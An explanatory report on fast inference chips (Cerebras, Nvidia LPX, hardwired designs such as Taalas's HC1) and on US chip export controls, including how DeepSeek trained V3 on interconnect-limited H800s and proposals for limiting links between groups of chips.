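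On gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family, Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user, "up to 30 times faster" than GPUs. That implies a GPU baseline of about 147 tokens per second, but The Next Web points out that Cerebras did not name the GPU systems it used for comparison. Earlier, the claimed multiple was more than 20 for both inference and training in a notice about Cerebras in an Amazon press release in March, and up to 15 for inference in the April prospectus. Doubling the clock speed would raise the multiple from 15 to 30 if GPUs had not improved. The Next Web gives a lower figure for an actual product, reporting that OpenAI's Ultrafast mode runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model roughly 14 times faster on Cerebras hardware.

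These inference chips are very likely several times faster than GPUs for a single user, but the exact multiple depends on how the GPU's operator balances speed against the number of users. Taalas claims even higher speeds for its hardwired chip, on a smaller model.

Throughput per chip is close to meaningless for comparing these designs. A Cerebras wafer is 58 times the size of the chip in Nvidia's B200, an earlier GPU, while an LPU holds too little data to run a useful language model on its own. If the LPX rack in the Gemma test served only one user, each of its 256 chips produced about 13 tokens per second, but it may have served many users at once, which would make the figure proportionally higher. Nvidia advises customers to keep work on GPUs when total output matters more than response time, as in bulk document processing. That advice is more informative, since Nvidia sells both products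 and has no obvious reason to understate what the LPU can do.

Nvidia claims that LPX racks combined with its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, deliver up to 35 times more tokens per megawatt than the GB200 NVL72. That figure depends on three conditions. The baseline is an older generation of GPU rack, so part of the gain comes from the newer GPUs. The comparison applies at 400 tokens per second per user, a speed that an ordinary GPU system can approach only by serving very few people at a time, which leaves most of its capacity unused. Nvidia's example also uses a model with 2 trillion weights and prompts of 400,000 tokens. The gap would be far smaller at the slower speeds that suit most users, and Nvidia's advice about bulk work implies that GPUs can be the better choice for such work.

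Cerebras claims a tenfold gain in throughput per watt for the CS-4. If the baseline is its own previous system, the gain would have to come from keeping the circuits busier or from the rest of the rack, because the wafer's arithmetic per watt appears unchanged. ServeTheHome infers from the company's statements that the new wafer does twice the arithmetic of the old one on about twice the power, around 54 kilowatts. That power figure is also uncertain. Three wafers at 54 kilowatts would draw 162 kilowatts, but The Register estimated 120 to 140 for the whole rack, about half the draw of comparable AMD and Nvidia racks.

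Cost per token is the least clear of the four. Artificial Analysis tracks what Groq's cloud charges, and the cheapest model, Llama 3.1 8B, costs $0.05 per million tokens. But a young company may sell below cost to win customers, so its prices may not reflect its costs. Cerebras had an adjusted operating margin of −14% in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue did not cover its spending, and it published no price for the CS-4. The analysts Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) expect each wafer to give users text twice as fast as before at about the same cost, but that is a comparison with Cerebras's previous product, not with GPUs. Nvidia advertises revenue instead of cost. It claims up to five times more revenue per megawatt from Vera Rubin alone than from the GB200 rack, and up to ten times with LPX added. Both figures assume that customers will pay extra for speed.

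A government planning to run AI in schools, clinics or tax offices would mostly care about total output for a given budget and power supply. Speed for one user, the best-documented advantage of these chips, matters more for programming agents, which take hundreds of steps in a row and wait for each one to finish. That speed is therefore least useful to the kind of recipient usually named in proposals for sharing the chips.

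### Why Nvidia pairs LPUs with GPUs

Nvidia has a commercial reason not to let the LPU replace its main product, the GPU, but the LPU's limited memory is also a reason to keep both. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has about 20.7 TB of HBM, more than 160 times the SRAM in an LPX rack. The GPU rack can hold the caches of many long conversations, and it has the arithmetic speed for prefill. The LPU is better at decode, which requires reading the weights rapidly and repeatedly. Nvidia describes three ways of dividing the work between them.

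In the simplest setup, the GPUs process the prompt and pass the finished KV cache to the LPUs, which generate the whole answer. The LPUs need more memory in this setup than in the others because they hold both the weights and the caches.

Another arrangement splits every layer of the model. A transformer layer has an attention part, which uses earlier tokens and so needs the cache, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately and needs only weights. The GPUs run the attention part and keep the cache, while the LPUs run the feed-forward part, and they exchange intermediate results at each layer for every token. The LPUs then don't have to store the cache, but in a mixture-of-experts model they still have to store most of the weights, which are in the feed-forward part. Such a model with 2 trillion weights would still need up to sixteen LPX racks at 8 bits per weight, or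 eight at 4 bits.

The remaining option, speculative decoding, needs far fewer LPUs because they run only a small model, which may fit in part of a single rack. The small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model, running on GPUs, checks them all at once and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. This check suits GPUs because it resembles prefill.

AMD and Cerebras plan to divide the work in much the same way. In July, AMD (2026) announced a partnership to combine its Helios GPU racks and Cerebras's wafers into one system, in which the GPUs will provide total throughput and the wafers will generate tokens quickly. Cerebras planned to offer the system on its own cloud first, in the second half of 2026.

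Nvidia describes Vera Rubin as a general-purpose machine for training and inference, so a supplier that didn't want to provide the means to train would have to sell LPX racks without the GPUs. One rack would then be enough to serve a model like Gemma 4 31B to a limited number of users, but the largest models would need many racks just to load.

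## What happened when export GPUs were limited only in their interconnect?

Nvidia's H800 is the closest thing to a real trial of selling chips deliberately made worse at training. It is an H100 GPU with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made so it could keep selling in China under the American export rule of October 2022. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train a model that came close to the best in the world, and published a detailed account of the work.

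### A GPU with slower links

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that passed both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold for the bandwidth of their links to other chips. The link threshold was 600 GB per second, counting traffic in both directions. The H100's NVLink links carry 900 GB per second. Nvidia cut this to 400 in the H800, which put the chip under the threshold. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a hardware paper from DeepSeek, lists only one other reduction, in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use but neural networks do not.

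The cut also affected only NVLink, which connects the eight GPUs in one server, or node. It more than halved NVLink's speed but didn't change the slower network between nodes, which matters just as much in a training run on thousands of GPUs. DeepSeek gave each GPU its own card for InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres, at 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second. The company describes these cards as compensation for NVLink's reduced speed, but Nvidia's own H100 servers have the same eight cards.

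DeepSeek's engineers planned on 160 GB per second from NVLink in each direction. The export GPU's advertised 400 GB per second covers both directions, so they were counting on 80% of the 200 available each way, presumably because that was what their software could achieve. At that speed, NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand. On an H100, also at 80%, it would have been about seven times as fast.

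### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well on benchmarks as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of the time. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 H800s.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
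|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Most of the saving came from the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs about one eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every weight for every token, took about 31 million H100-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens. Per token, it took roughly eleven times as much GPU time as V3 and used roughly eleven times as many weights, so an hour on an H800 did about as many multiplications as an hour on an H100. The comparison is rough, and it favors the H800 because DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in a format that is up to twice as fast. The slower links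 could therefore have cut DeepSeek's training speed by as much as half, but not by anything like a factor of ten.

The same design puts a heavy load on the links between GPUs. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes. Each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and back, in both the forward and backward passes. This traffic took about as long as the computation, so GPUs that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

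V3 picks eight experts for each token, and these could be in eight different nodes. DeepSeek reduced traffic between nodes by limiting each token to four. The token crosses InfiniBand once to each node, arriving at the GPU with the same position in the node as the one that sent it. That GPU passes it over NVLink to the neighbours that hold the experts. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could use an average of 3.2 experts in each node, or about 13 across four nodes, before NVLink became the bottleneck. V3 uses only eight, so NVLink had capacity to spare in this part of the work, even though the export rule had slowed it.

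The engineers avoided most of the remaining delay by overlapping communication with computation, using a schedule they call DualPipe. They divided V3's layers among 16 groups of GPUs that work like stations on an assembly line, each processing a small batch of text and handing it to the next. In the backward pass, the batches return in the opposite direction. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the line, so each station has one batch going forward and another going backward. While a GPU computes on one batch, its links carry data for the other. When communication and computation take about equal time, a complete overlap nearly halves the total time.

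Feeding both ends also cuts the time that stations spend idle at the start and end of each step. For a standard schedule the idle time is

(S − 1) × (F + B)

where S is the number of stations, F the time for one batch's forward pass and B the time for its backward pass. For DualPipe it is

(S/2 − 1) × (P + B − 3W)

where P is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pair, and W is the part of the backward pass that calculates the gradient for the weights. Suppose F is 1, B is 2 and W is 1, and set P at 3, as if the overlap itself saved nothing. With 16 stations, the idle time falls from 45 units to 14.

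DualPipe requires each GPU to hold two copies of its share of the weights, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on every H800, about 15%, to move data. Its engineers programmed these blocks in a low-level instruction language below Nvidia's usual software.

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication in 8-bit floating point, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. It also halves the size of the activations that GPUs store and send to each other. As in inference, outliers can cause large rounding errors. Software scales each group of numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single outlier can leave the rest of its group badly rounded. DeepSeek limited these errors by keeping the groups small, with one scale for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights.

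The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums long rows of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total into 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. It kept the attention part of each layer and some other sensitive operations at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit method changed the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by less than 0.25%.

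By using memory carefully, DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix across several GPUs that then exchange partial results at every layer. Tensor parallelism relies heavily on fast NVLink, so using it would have put the H800 furthest behind the H100.

### What the figures leave out

The $5.576 million is an estimated rental bill for one successful run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change one part of a design to find out what it contributes. These included trials of 8-bit training, and V3 also builds on methods DeepSeek developed for its predecessor, V2. The figure also leaves out salaries and data, and a company that buys its GPUs has to pay for all 2,048 at the start. A country that wants to develop its own models needs chips for experiments as well as for the final run, so the 2,048 H800s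 used for this run would not have been enough to develop V3 from scratch.

Nobody has published the same run on H100s, so the exact effect of the slower links is unknown. Part of it is visible in the 15% of processing blocks that DeepSeek reserved for communication, though a team with H100s might also reserve some, since much of the traffic went over InfiniBand. The largest burden was probably the skilled programming, which a company only has to do once. DeepSeek then published its methods, so the next team can adopt them with much less work. A moderate limit on links therefore hinders teams with average engineers most and teams with excellent engineers much less, which is the opposite of what a rule aimed at a rival country's strongest developers should do.

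### From links to arithmetic to licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its limit on interconnect speed in October 2023, fourteen months before DeepSeek released V3, so DeepSeek's success did not cause the change. The new rule was based on arithmetic speed. The H800 now needed an export licence too, because its arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had the opposite limitation to the H800. Its links to other chips run at full speed, and its memory is larger and faster than an H100's, but it can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second.

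| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory read speed | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 is better than the H100 at generating text one token at a time. Running Gemma 4 31B, which requires reading 31 GB for every token, it could generate up to about 129 tokens per second for one user, against 108 for the H100. It is much worse for training. Matching the arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. Scheduling methods like DualPipe can't make up the difference, because they only keep a chip's circuits busy, and the H20 can do far fewer operations per second. A limit on arithmetic is therefore harder to engineer around than a moderate limit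 on links. It still only makes training more expensive, since a buyer can get more chips or find a model design that needs less arithmetic, as DeepSeek did with its mixture of experts.

The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

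The Bureau's January 2026 rule put this into effect through case-by-case review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the main conditions are that exporters certify that the sales will not delay American orders, that shipments to China do not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, and that the chips pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which makes them liable for the 25% tariff. Some researchers estimated that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The H200 has the full-speed links that the 2022 rule was meant to keep out of China.

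Far fewer chips arrived, partly because the Chinese government had its own reasons to keep them out. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

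*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. It also reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, and that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Ten thousand H200s is nearly five times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for V3, and each H200 has more memory and faster links than an H800.

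Also in November, the Bureau announced a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely, without importing them (BIS 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the rule. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 has a total of about 32 million. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds up the performance of facilities networked to work as one, so splitting a cluster between two linked buildings does not avoid it. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

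Weakening export chips does little to restrict a buyer who can also get the full-strength versions. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that the company itself had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Stricter limits on a group of chips

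Two proposals would limit the links between chips far more severely than on the H800. They would keep the chips and the links inside a small group at full speed, and restrict the data that can leave the group.

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND, an American research organization, developed the "fixed set" idea that the Bureau had sketched three months earlier. In the Bureau's example, up to 256 chips would share 1 GB per second of bandwidth to anything outside the set. The same number of GPUs in the DeepSeek cluster that trained V3 had a combined 12,800 GB per second of InfiniBand bandwidth, so V3 is weak evidence against the fixed set.

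The chips themselves would have to enforce the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips, so that a chip can confirm which others it is connected to and a regulator can cap their number. Encryption would also protect model weights from theft in transit between chips, which gives owners some reason to want it. The paper leaves open how to make the mechanism withstand physical attacks, possibly by states, and how to fit it to the many ways companies wire their data centres.

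Even if nobody gets around the restriction, a fixed set of chips can train a large model, given time. A set of 256 H800s has about 20 TB of memory, roughly twice what V3's weights, gradients and optimizer records need at 16 bytes per weight. DeepSeek's engineers would have had to rearrange their layout, which used 1,024 GPUs together. If they lost no efficiency, one set could complete V3's pre-training in about 14 months without sending data outside it, a serious delay compared with two months. But chips four times as fast would take under four months, so the rule would have to allow fewer chips per set with each generation or cap the set's total computing power.

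Scher and Thiergart propose something similar, a "pod" of, for example, 128 chips. Their illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second is 8,000 times tighter than the Bureau's, and it depends mainly on cables and inspectors rather than on the chip. They expect this to require physical access to the data centre, but only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. A pod of 128 H800s working alone would need more than two years to pre-train V3.

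A pod's limit holds only while inspectors are present, which is a problem if the country receiving the chips may later expel the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a secure processor to each chip to control which other chips it can communicate with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. That would make the pod more like RAND's fixed set, and equally hard to protect from a state that has the hardware in its own laboratories.

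### Training that communicates less

Groups of chips can train one model without pooling their gradients after every step, although both proposals assume they must. Each group can start from the same weights, train separately for many steps, and then share the total change it has made. The groups average these changes and continue from the result. They can also compress what they send by leaving out detail that makes little difference. Because the groups' weights diverge between exchanges, this method may need more steps, or produce a slightly worse model, than constant communication would. Developers can therefore do more arithmetic to use less bandwidth.

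Sharing updates less often is a good trade for anyone whose chips are restricted in interconnect but not in arithmetic. At 1 GB per second, DeepSeek-V3's gradient would take about 22 minutes to leave a fixed set of chips, which is too long to exchange it at every step. Sharing once every hundred steps cuts the average to about 13 seconds per step, even before any compression, with the same chips and under the same regulatory limit.

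Scher and Thiergart treat training runs split across several sites as one of the main difficulties in verifying any agreement. They suggest that groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a state secretly breaking an agreement would be especially likely to do this. Inspectors might then have to watch quite small data centres. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology saw the same problem in monitoring cloud customers. If someone could split a run across ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny would have to be about ten times lower, which would catch many researchers and companies doing nothing wrong.

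A tight limit could still be useful for some years. At 1 megabit per second, a model the size of V3 would need about 30 hours of transfer per step even after a hundredfold cut in the data sent, so a trainer would need compression as well, and progress in compression is hard to forecast. But somebody has to keep checking the limit against current methods and tighten it when they improve. The Bureau could replace its limit on links after a year because it needed nobody else's consent, whereas parties to a treaty would have to agree on each revision. Chips already delivered would also keep their original limit. The 2023 rule stopped new sales of the H800, but the H800s already in China stayed there, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

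## How are a model's weights built into a chip?

The factory forms a hardwired chip's weights as part of its structure, so software cannot change them. DeepSeek's engineers, by contrast, could work around the H800's slow links because they could still program the rest of that chip. Designers give up this flexibility so that the chip never has to fetch weights from memory and can multiply with much smaller circuits, because they know the weights in advance.

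### Why fixed weights save energy and silicon

Fetching a model's weights from memory takes more energy than the arithmetic done with them. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the power that today's inference systems use to this fetching. Keeping the weights in SRAM, as Groq and Cerebras do, shortens the distance they travel, but reading a number from SRAM typically takes several times as much energy as the arithmetic. In a hardwired chip, each weight is built into the circuit that uses it, so only the activations move.

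A circuit that multiplies by one fixed weight can be smaller than a general multiplier, which has to handle any pair of numbers. Multiplying by 2 needs no logic, because doubling a binary number just shifts its digits one place, which can be done with wires. Multiplying by 3 takes one shift and one addition. For the 4-bit floating-point format that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses, Liu and colleagues put the average multiply-by-constant circuit at 42.5 transistors, about a sixth as many as a general multiplier needs.

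However, a hardwired chip needs a separate circuit for each weight, whereas a GPU runs billions of weights through the same multipliers, one after another. Each weight of gpt-oss-120b takes more than 200 transistors, including the adder that collects the products. A 5-nanometre process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 120 billion weights would need about 176,000 square millimetres. The largest chips that factories normally print measure a little over 800 square millimetres, so the model would fill more than 200 chips, each with a different pattern that needs its own expensive photomasks.

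### Storing the weights in the wires

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, propose shrinking this area with a method they call metal embedding. A chip has a layer of transistors with a stack of metal layers above it. In most chips the metal only connects the transistors, but in theirs the route a wire takes through the metal also records a weight.

The method depends on the small number of values that a 4-bit weight can take. To compute one output number, a circuit that engineers call a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A neuron in gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 inputs but only 16 possible weight values, so each value occurs 180 times on average. Inputs that share a weight *a* don't need separate multiplications, because

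a·x₁ + a·x₂ + a·x₃ = a·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The designers divide each neuron into 16 regions, one for each possible weight value, and run a wire from each input to the region for its weight.

Suppose a neuron has eight inputs, and each weight can only be −1, 1, 2 or 3. The inputs are 5, 3, 6, 1, 2, 7, 4 and 3, and their weights are 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, −1 and 2. Computing the weighted sum directly takes eight multiplications: 15 + 3 + 12 + 3 + 2 + 21 − 4 + 6 = 58.

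In the metal-embedded neuron, the first, fourth and sixth inputs have the weight 3, so their wires all run to the region for that weight. Each input arrives one binary digit at a time, lowest digit first. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its wire carries a 1, then a 0, then a 1. At each clock tick, a region only has to count its wires that carry a 1.

| Region's weight | Inputs wired to it | 1s at the first tick | 1s at the second tick | 1s at the third tick |
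|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, 1, 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counts times weights, added up | | 12 | 9 | 7 |

Digits at the second tick are worth 2 and those at the third are worth 4, so the answer is 12 + 2 × 9 + 4 × 7 = 58. The neuron uses four constant multipliers instead of eight. With 2,880 inputs and 16 possible weight values, the design needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880, and the adder at the end combines 16 numbers instead of 2,880.

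The weights are stored only in the wiring above the transistors. If a new version of the model changed the seventh weight from −1 to 2, the factory would run that weight's wire to a different region and leave everything below it unchanged. The same transistors must therefore work for any set of weights, even though some neurons might use a value 50 times and others 500. Liu and colleagues build each neuron's counters from 106 slices of 32 inputs, which makes room for 3,392 inputs, and the upper wires assign the slices to regions as needed. Each region can leave at most 31 places empty in its last slice, or 496 across the 16 regions, so the neuron's 512 spare places are enough.

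The model would occupy 16 chips. Their transistors and lower metal layers are identical, and only four upper metal layers differ between them. The chips can therefore share 60 of about 70 photomasks, including all of the most expensive kind, which removes most of the cost that ruled out the direct method.

Each chip measures 827 square millimetres, and the whole model takes up 13,232 square millimetres, about a thirteenth of the direct estimate. This total includes on-chip memory and links between chips, which the direct estimate omits. In a separate test on a matrix of 1,024 by 128 weights, the metal-embedded circuit took up 5% less area than the SRAM that an ordinary chip would need just to store those weights.

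Nobody has manufactured this design. The team laid out a chip for a 5-nanometre process, used standard design software to confirm that it meets the manufacturing rules and can run at 1 gigahertz, and simulated the links between the chips. That is decent evidence for the chip's area, but the speed comparisons are much weaker. Liu and colleagues report 249,960 tokens per second for the whole system, 5,555 times their total of 45 for an H100. That H100 figure is slow even for a single user on current GPU services. The system handles up to 216 conversations at once, so at full load each user would get about 1,160 tokens per second. Their Cerebras figure of 2,940 comes from its public cloud, where customers see only the speed of their own requests. The comparison is therefore between the total for many users and roughly the speed for one, and a single user would get text faster from Cerebras.

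The hardwired weights cover 69% of each chip but use only a quarter of its power in simulation, partly because gpt-oss-120b activates just 4 of its 128 experts at a time. The KV cache buffer and the connection to HBM together use almost half, so the cache becomes the main use of power once the weights no longer have to be moved.

### The HC1

Taalas released a hardwired chip, the HC1, in February 2026, with Llama 3.1 8B built in. Taalas calls it a technology demonstrator, and customers can use it through a chatbot and an online service. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in a 6-nanometre process. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), it measures 815 square millimetres, about as large as a single chip can be, and has 53 billion transistors. One card draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts.

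The chip has two kinds of memory, and both do arithmetic on what they store. The weights sit in mask ROM, and the KV cache and any LoRA adapters sit in SRAM. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the multiplication for them, using a fully digital method that the company keeps secret. Outsiders can't check how it works, but the transistor count makes it plausible that Taalas has found something much smaller than an ordinary constant multiplier. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for eight billion weights, which is fewer than seven per weight for everything on the chip, including the SRAM. The multiply-by-constant circuit that Liu and colleagues describe needs 42.5 transistors.

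TSMC changes only two of the chip's metal layers to build in a different model. Taalas says it can go from receiving a model's weights to working cards in two months.

In the company's own test, the HC1 generated about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with a prompt and an answer of about 1,000 tokens each. No outside laboratory had benchmarked it at launch, but heise online got almost 16,000 from the public chatbot, which makes the claim credible for short conversations. For the same model, heise online lists about 1,936 tokens per second on Cerebras, measured by Artificial Analysis, and about 230 on Nvidia's H200, according to Nvidia. To match the HC1, an ordinary chip storing this model at 4 bits per weight would have to read 68 terabytes per second, about 20 times what an H100's memory can deliver.

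A chip that generates 17,000 tokens per second at 200 watts uses about 12 millijoules per token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 994 millijoules per token on a B300 serving a smaller model to one user, but GPUs use far less energy per token when they serve many users.

The HC1's answers are worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits because low-precision formats had no common standard when it began the design, and Bajic concedes that this reduces quality somewhat. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter post by a contractor who worked on the chip's quantization and evaluation, says that the compression "clearly impacts model quality" and is very aggressive for Llama 3.1. A contractor for the company has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Neither Bajic nor the post gives a score, and heise online notes that the effect on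 tasks harder than simple chat is unclear.

Taalas planned to use a standard 4-bit floating-point format in its second-generation chip, the HC2, and expected each chip to hold 20 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would then need about 50 chips. Taalas has also simulated DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights, running across several chips. The Kaitchup reports that the simulation reached about 12,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas scheduled the first large model on the HC2 for this winter.

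### Two research designs

Two university teams have designed smaller hardwired chips for phones, robots and other low-power devices. Neither chip has been manufactured, but both teams have published the details that Taalas withholds, and their designs show how much of a chip the writable parts take up.

*ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores a Llama model in ROM and keeps the LoRA adapters and KV cache in SRAM. An ordinary ROM has a grid of wires with a transistor at each crossing, which the factory either connects or leaves unconnected to store a 1 or a 0. This takes one transistor per bit, while SRAM takes six. *ROMA* uses even fewer by grouping the grid's rows in fours. Four bits can form only 16 patterns, so a small shared circuit generates all 16, and each column is wired to the one it needs. This cuts the number of transistors to about a quarter but adds wiring, and the ROM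 shrinks by about 40%.

The extra wiring in this ROM fills the metal layers but leaves the silicon below mostly empty, while arithmetic circuits fill the silicon and need little metal, so Wang and colleagues place the ROM directly above the arithmetic circuits. In a simulated 7-nanometre chip of 504 square millimetres that draws 33 watts, they fit a Llama with three billion weights at 4 bits each, or one with eight billion at 2 bits. The smaller model writes up to 31,800 tokens per second when the cache is empty. It slows as the conversation grows, because the chip has to read more of the cache for each token, but still writes more than 10,000 tokens per second when the conversation reaches 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues evaluated speed, area and power, but not how well the eight-billion-weight Llama answers at 2 bits.

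*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip for models trained to use only three weight values, −1, 0 and 1. Engineers call these 1.58-bit models because a choice among three values carries about 1.58 bits. Instead of multiplying each input by a weight, the chip adds the input, subtracts it or skips it. Each transistor stores two weights. It has a terminal on either side, and the factory sets the weights by connecting each terminal to one of three lines that carry different voltages. The chip reads one weight from each side.

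BitROM also keeps the KV cache for the first tokens of a conversation on the chip, in eDRAM, which holds more data than SRAM in the same area but loses it unless it is refreshed regularly. Reading a row refreshes it, and the model reads the whole cache for every new token, so the chip needs no separate refresh as long as it generates a token at least every 64 milliseconds or so. The first tokens are the best ones to keep there because the chip reads them most often. Over 128 tokens, the chip makes 8,256 reads of cached tokens, and 3,600 of them go to the first 32. Keeping those 32 on the chip cuts reads from external memory by 43.6%. Zhang and colleagues laid out the chip in an old 65-nanometre process and simulated it on sequences of 32 to 256 tokens, which is enough for a short command or question.

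They also tested how far adapters can change a model whose main weights are fixed. Adapters that added about 0.2% to the weights of Falcon3-7B, a small open model, raised its share of exactly correct answers on a reading test from 3.8% to 12.1%. Putting adapters on every part of the model raised the share only to 13.6%, so in these tests adapters improved a poor model but did not make it good.

### What has to stay writable

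Every one of these designs still needs memory that changes as the chip runs.

| What changes | Liu and colleagues | HC1 | ROMA | BitROM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 320 MB of SRAM per chip, then HBM | SRAM | 288 MB of SRAM, shared with adapters | eDRAM for the first tokens, external DRAM for the rest |
| Intermediate results for the current tokens | Same SRAM | Undisclosed | 16 MB of SRAM | Small on-chip buffers |
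| Adapter weights | None yet, planned | SRAM | SRAM | 6-bit weights in an added unit |

Any transformer needs the items in the first two rows. Adapters are optional, though three of the four designs include them, and Liu and colleagues see no obvious technical obstacle to adding them. Their design keeps the embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers, in HBM, so a small part of the model stays rewritable even though the team describes the model's weights as hardwired. The controls are adjustable too, and the HC1's users can set the length of its context window, which is how much text the model can consider at once.

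### Short conversations and coarse weights

The writable memory limits how long a conversation can be, and the chip has little room for it. At 16 bits per number, Llama 3.1 8B needs 131 KB of cache for each token, which takes more than six million transistors in SRAM. If Bajic's figure of one transistor per weight is right, the HC1 uses eight billion transistors to hold the weights, and the same number used as SRAM could cache only about 1,270 tokens. Even if all the chip's remaining transistors were SRAM, with none left for arithmetic or control, the cache could hold no more than about 7,200 tokens. The real limit must be lower, unless Taalas compresses the cache. On a GPU, the same model can handle 128,000 tokens.

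Adapters and tokens share the chip's SRAM. Wang and colleagues calculate that ROMA with a small adapter could hold 736 tokens with 64 MB of SRAM and 3,808 with 256 MB. Each extra megabyte holds 16 tokens, and the adapter takes up about 18 MB. An adapter four times as large would need about 72 MB, and Wang and colleagues find that it leaves no room for tokens on the 64 MB chip. With the 288 MB they chose, the limit is about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 English words. That is enough to answer a question about a letter, but the chip would have to process a long medical file or a programming agent's record of its work in pieces.

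Outside memory, as in the designs with HBM and DRAM, lifts the limit but brings back the wait for memory reads that hardwiring was meant to avoid. A conversation of 128,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B has a cache of about 17 GB, and the chip has to read all of it for each new token. With an H100's memory, a hardwired chip could write at most about 200 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 160 for a GPU that also had to read 4 GB of weights. Most of the HC1's advantage is therefore limited to short conversations, at least with a model this small.

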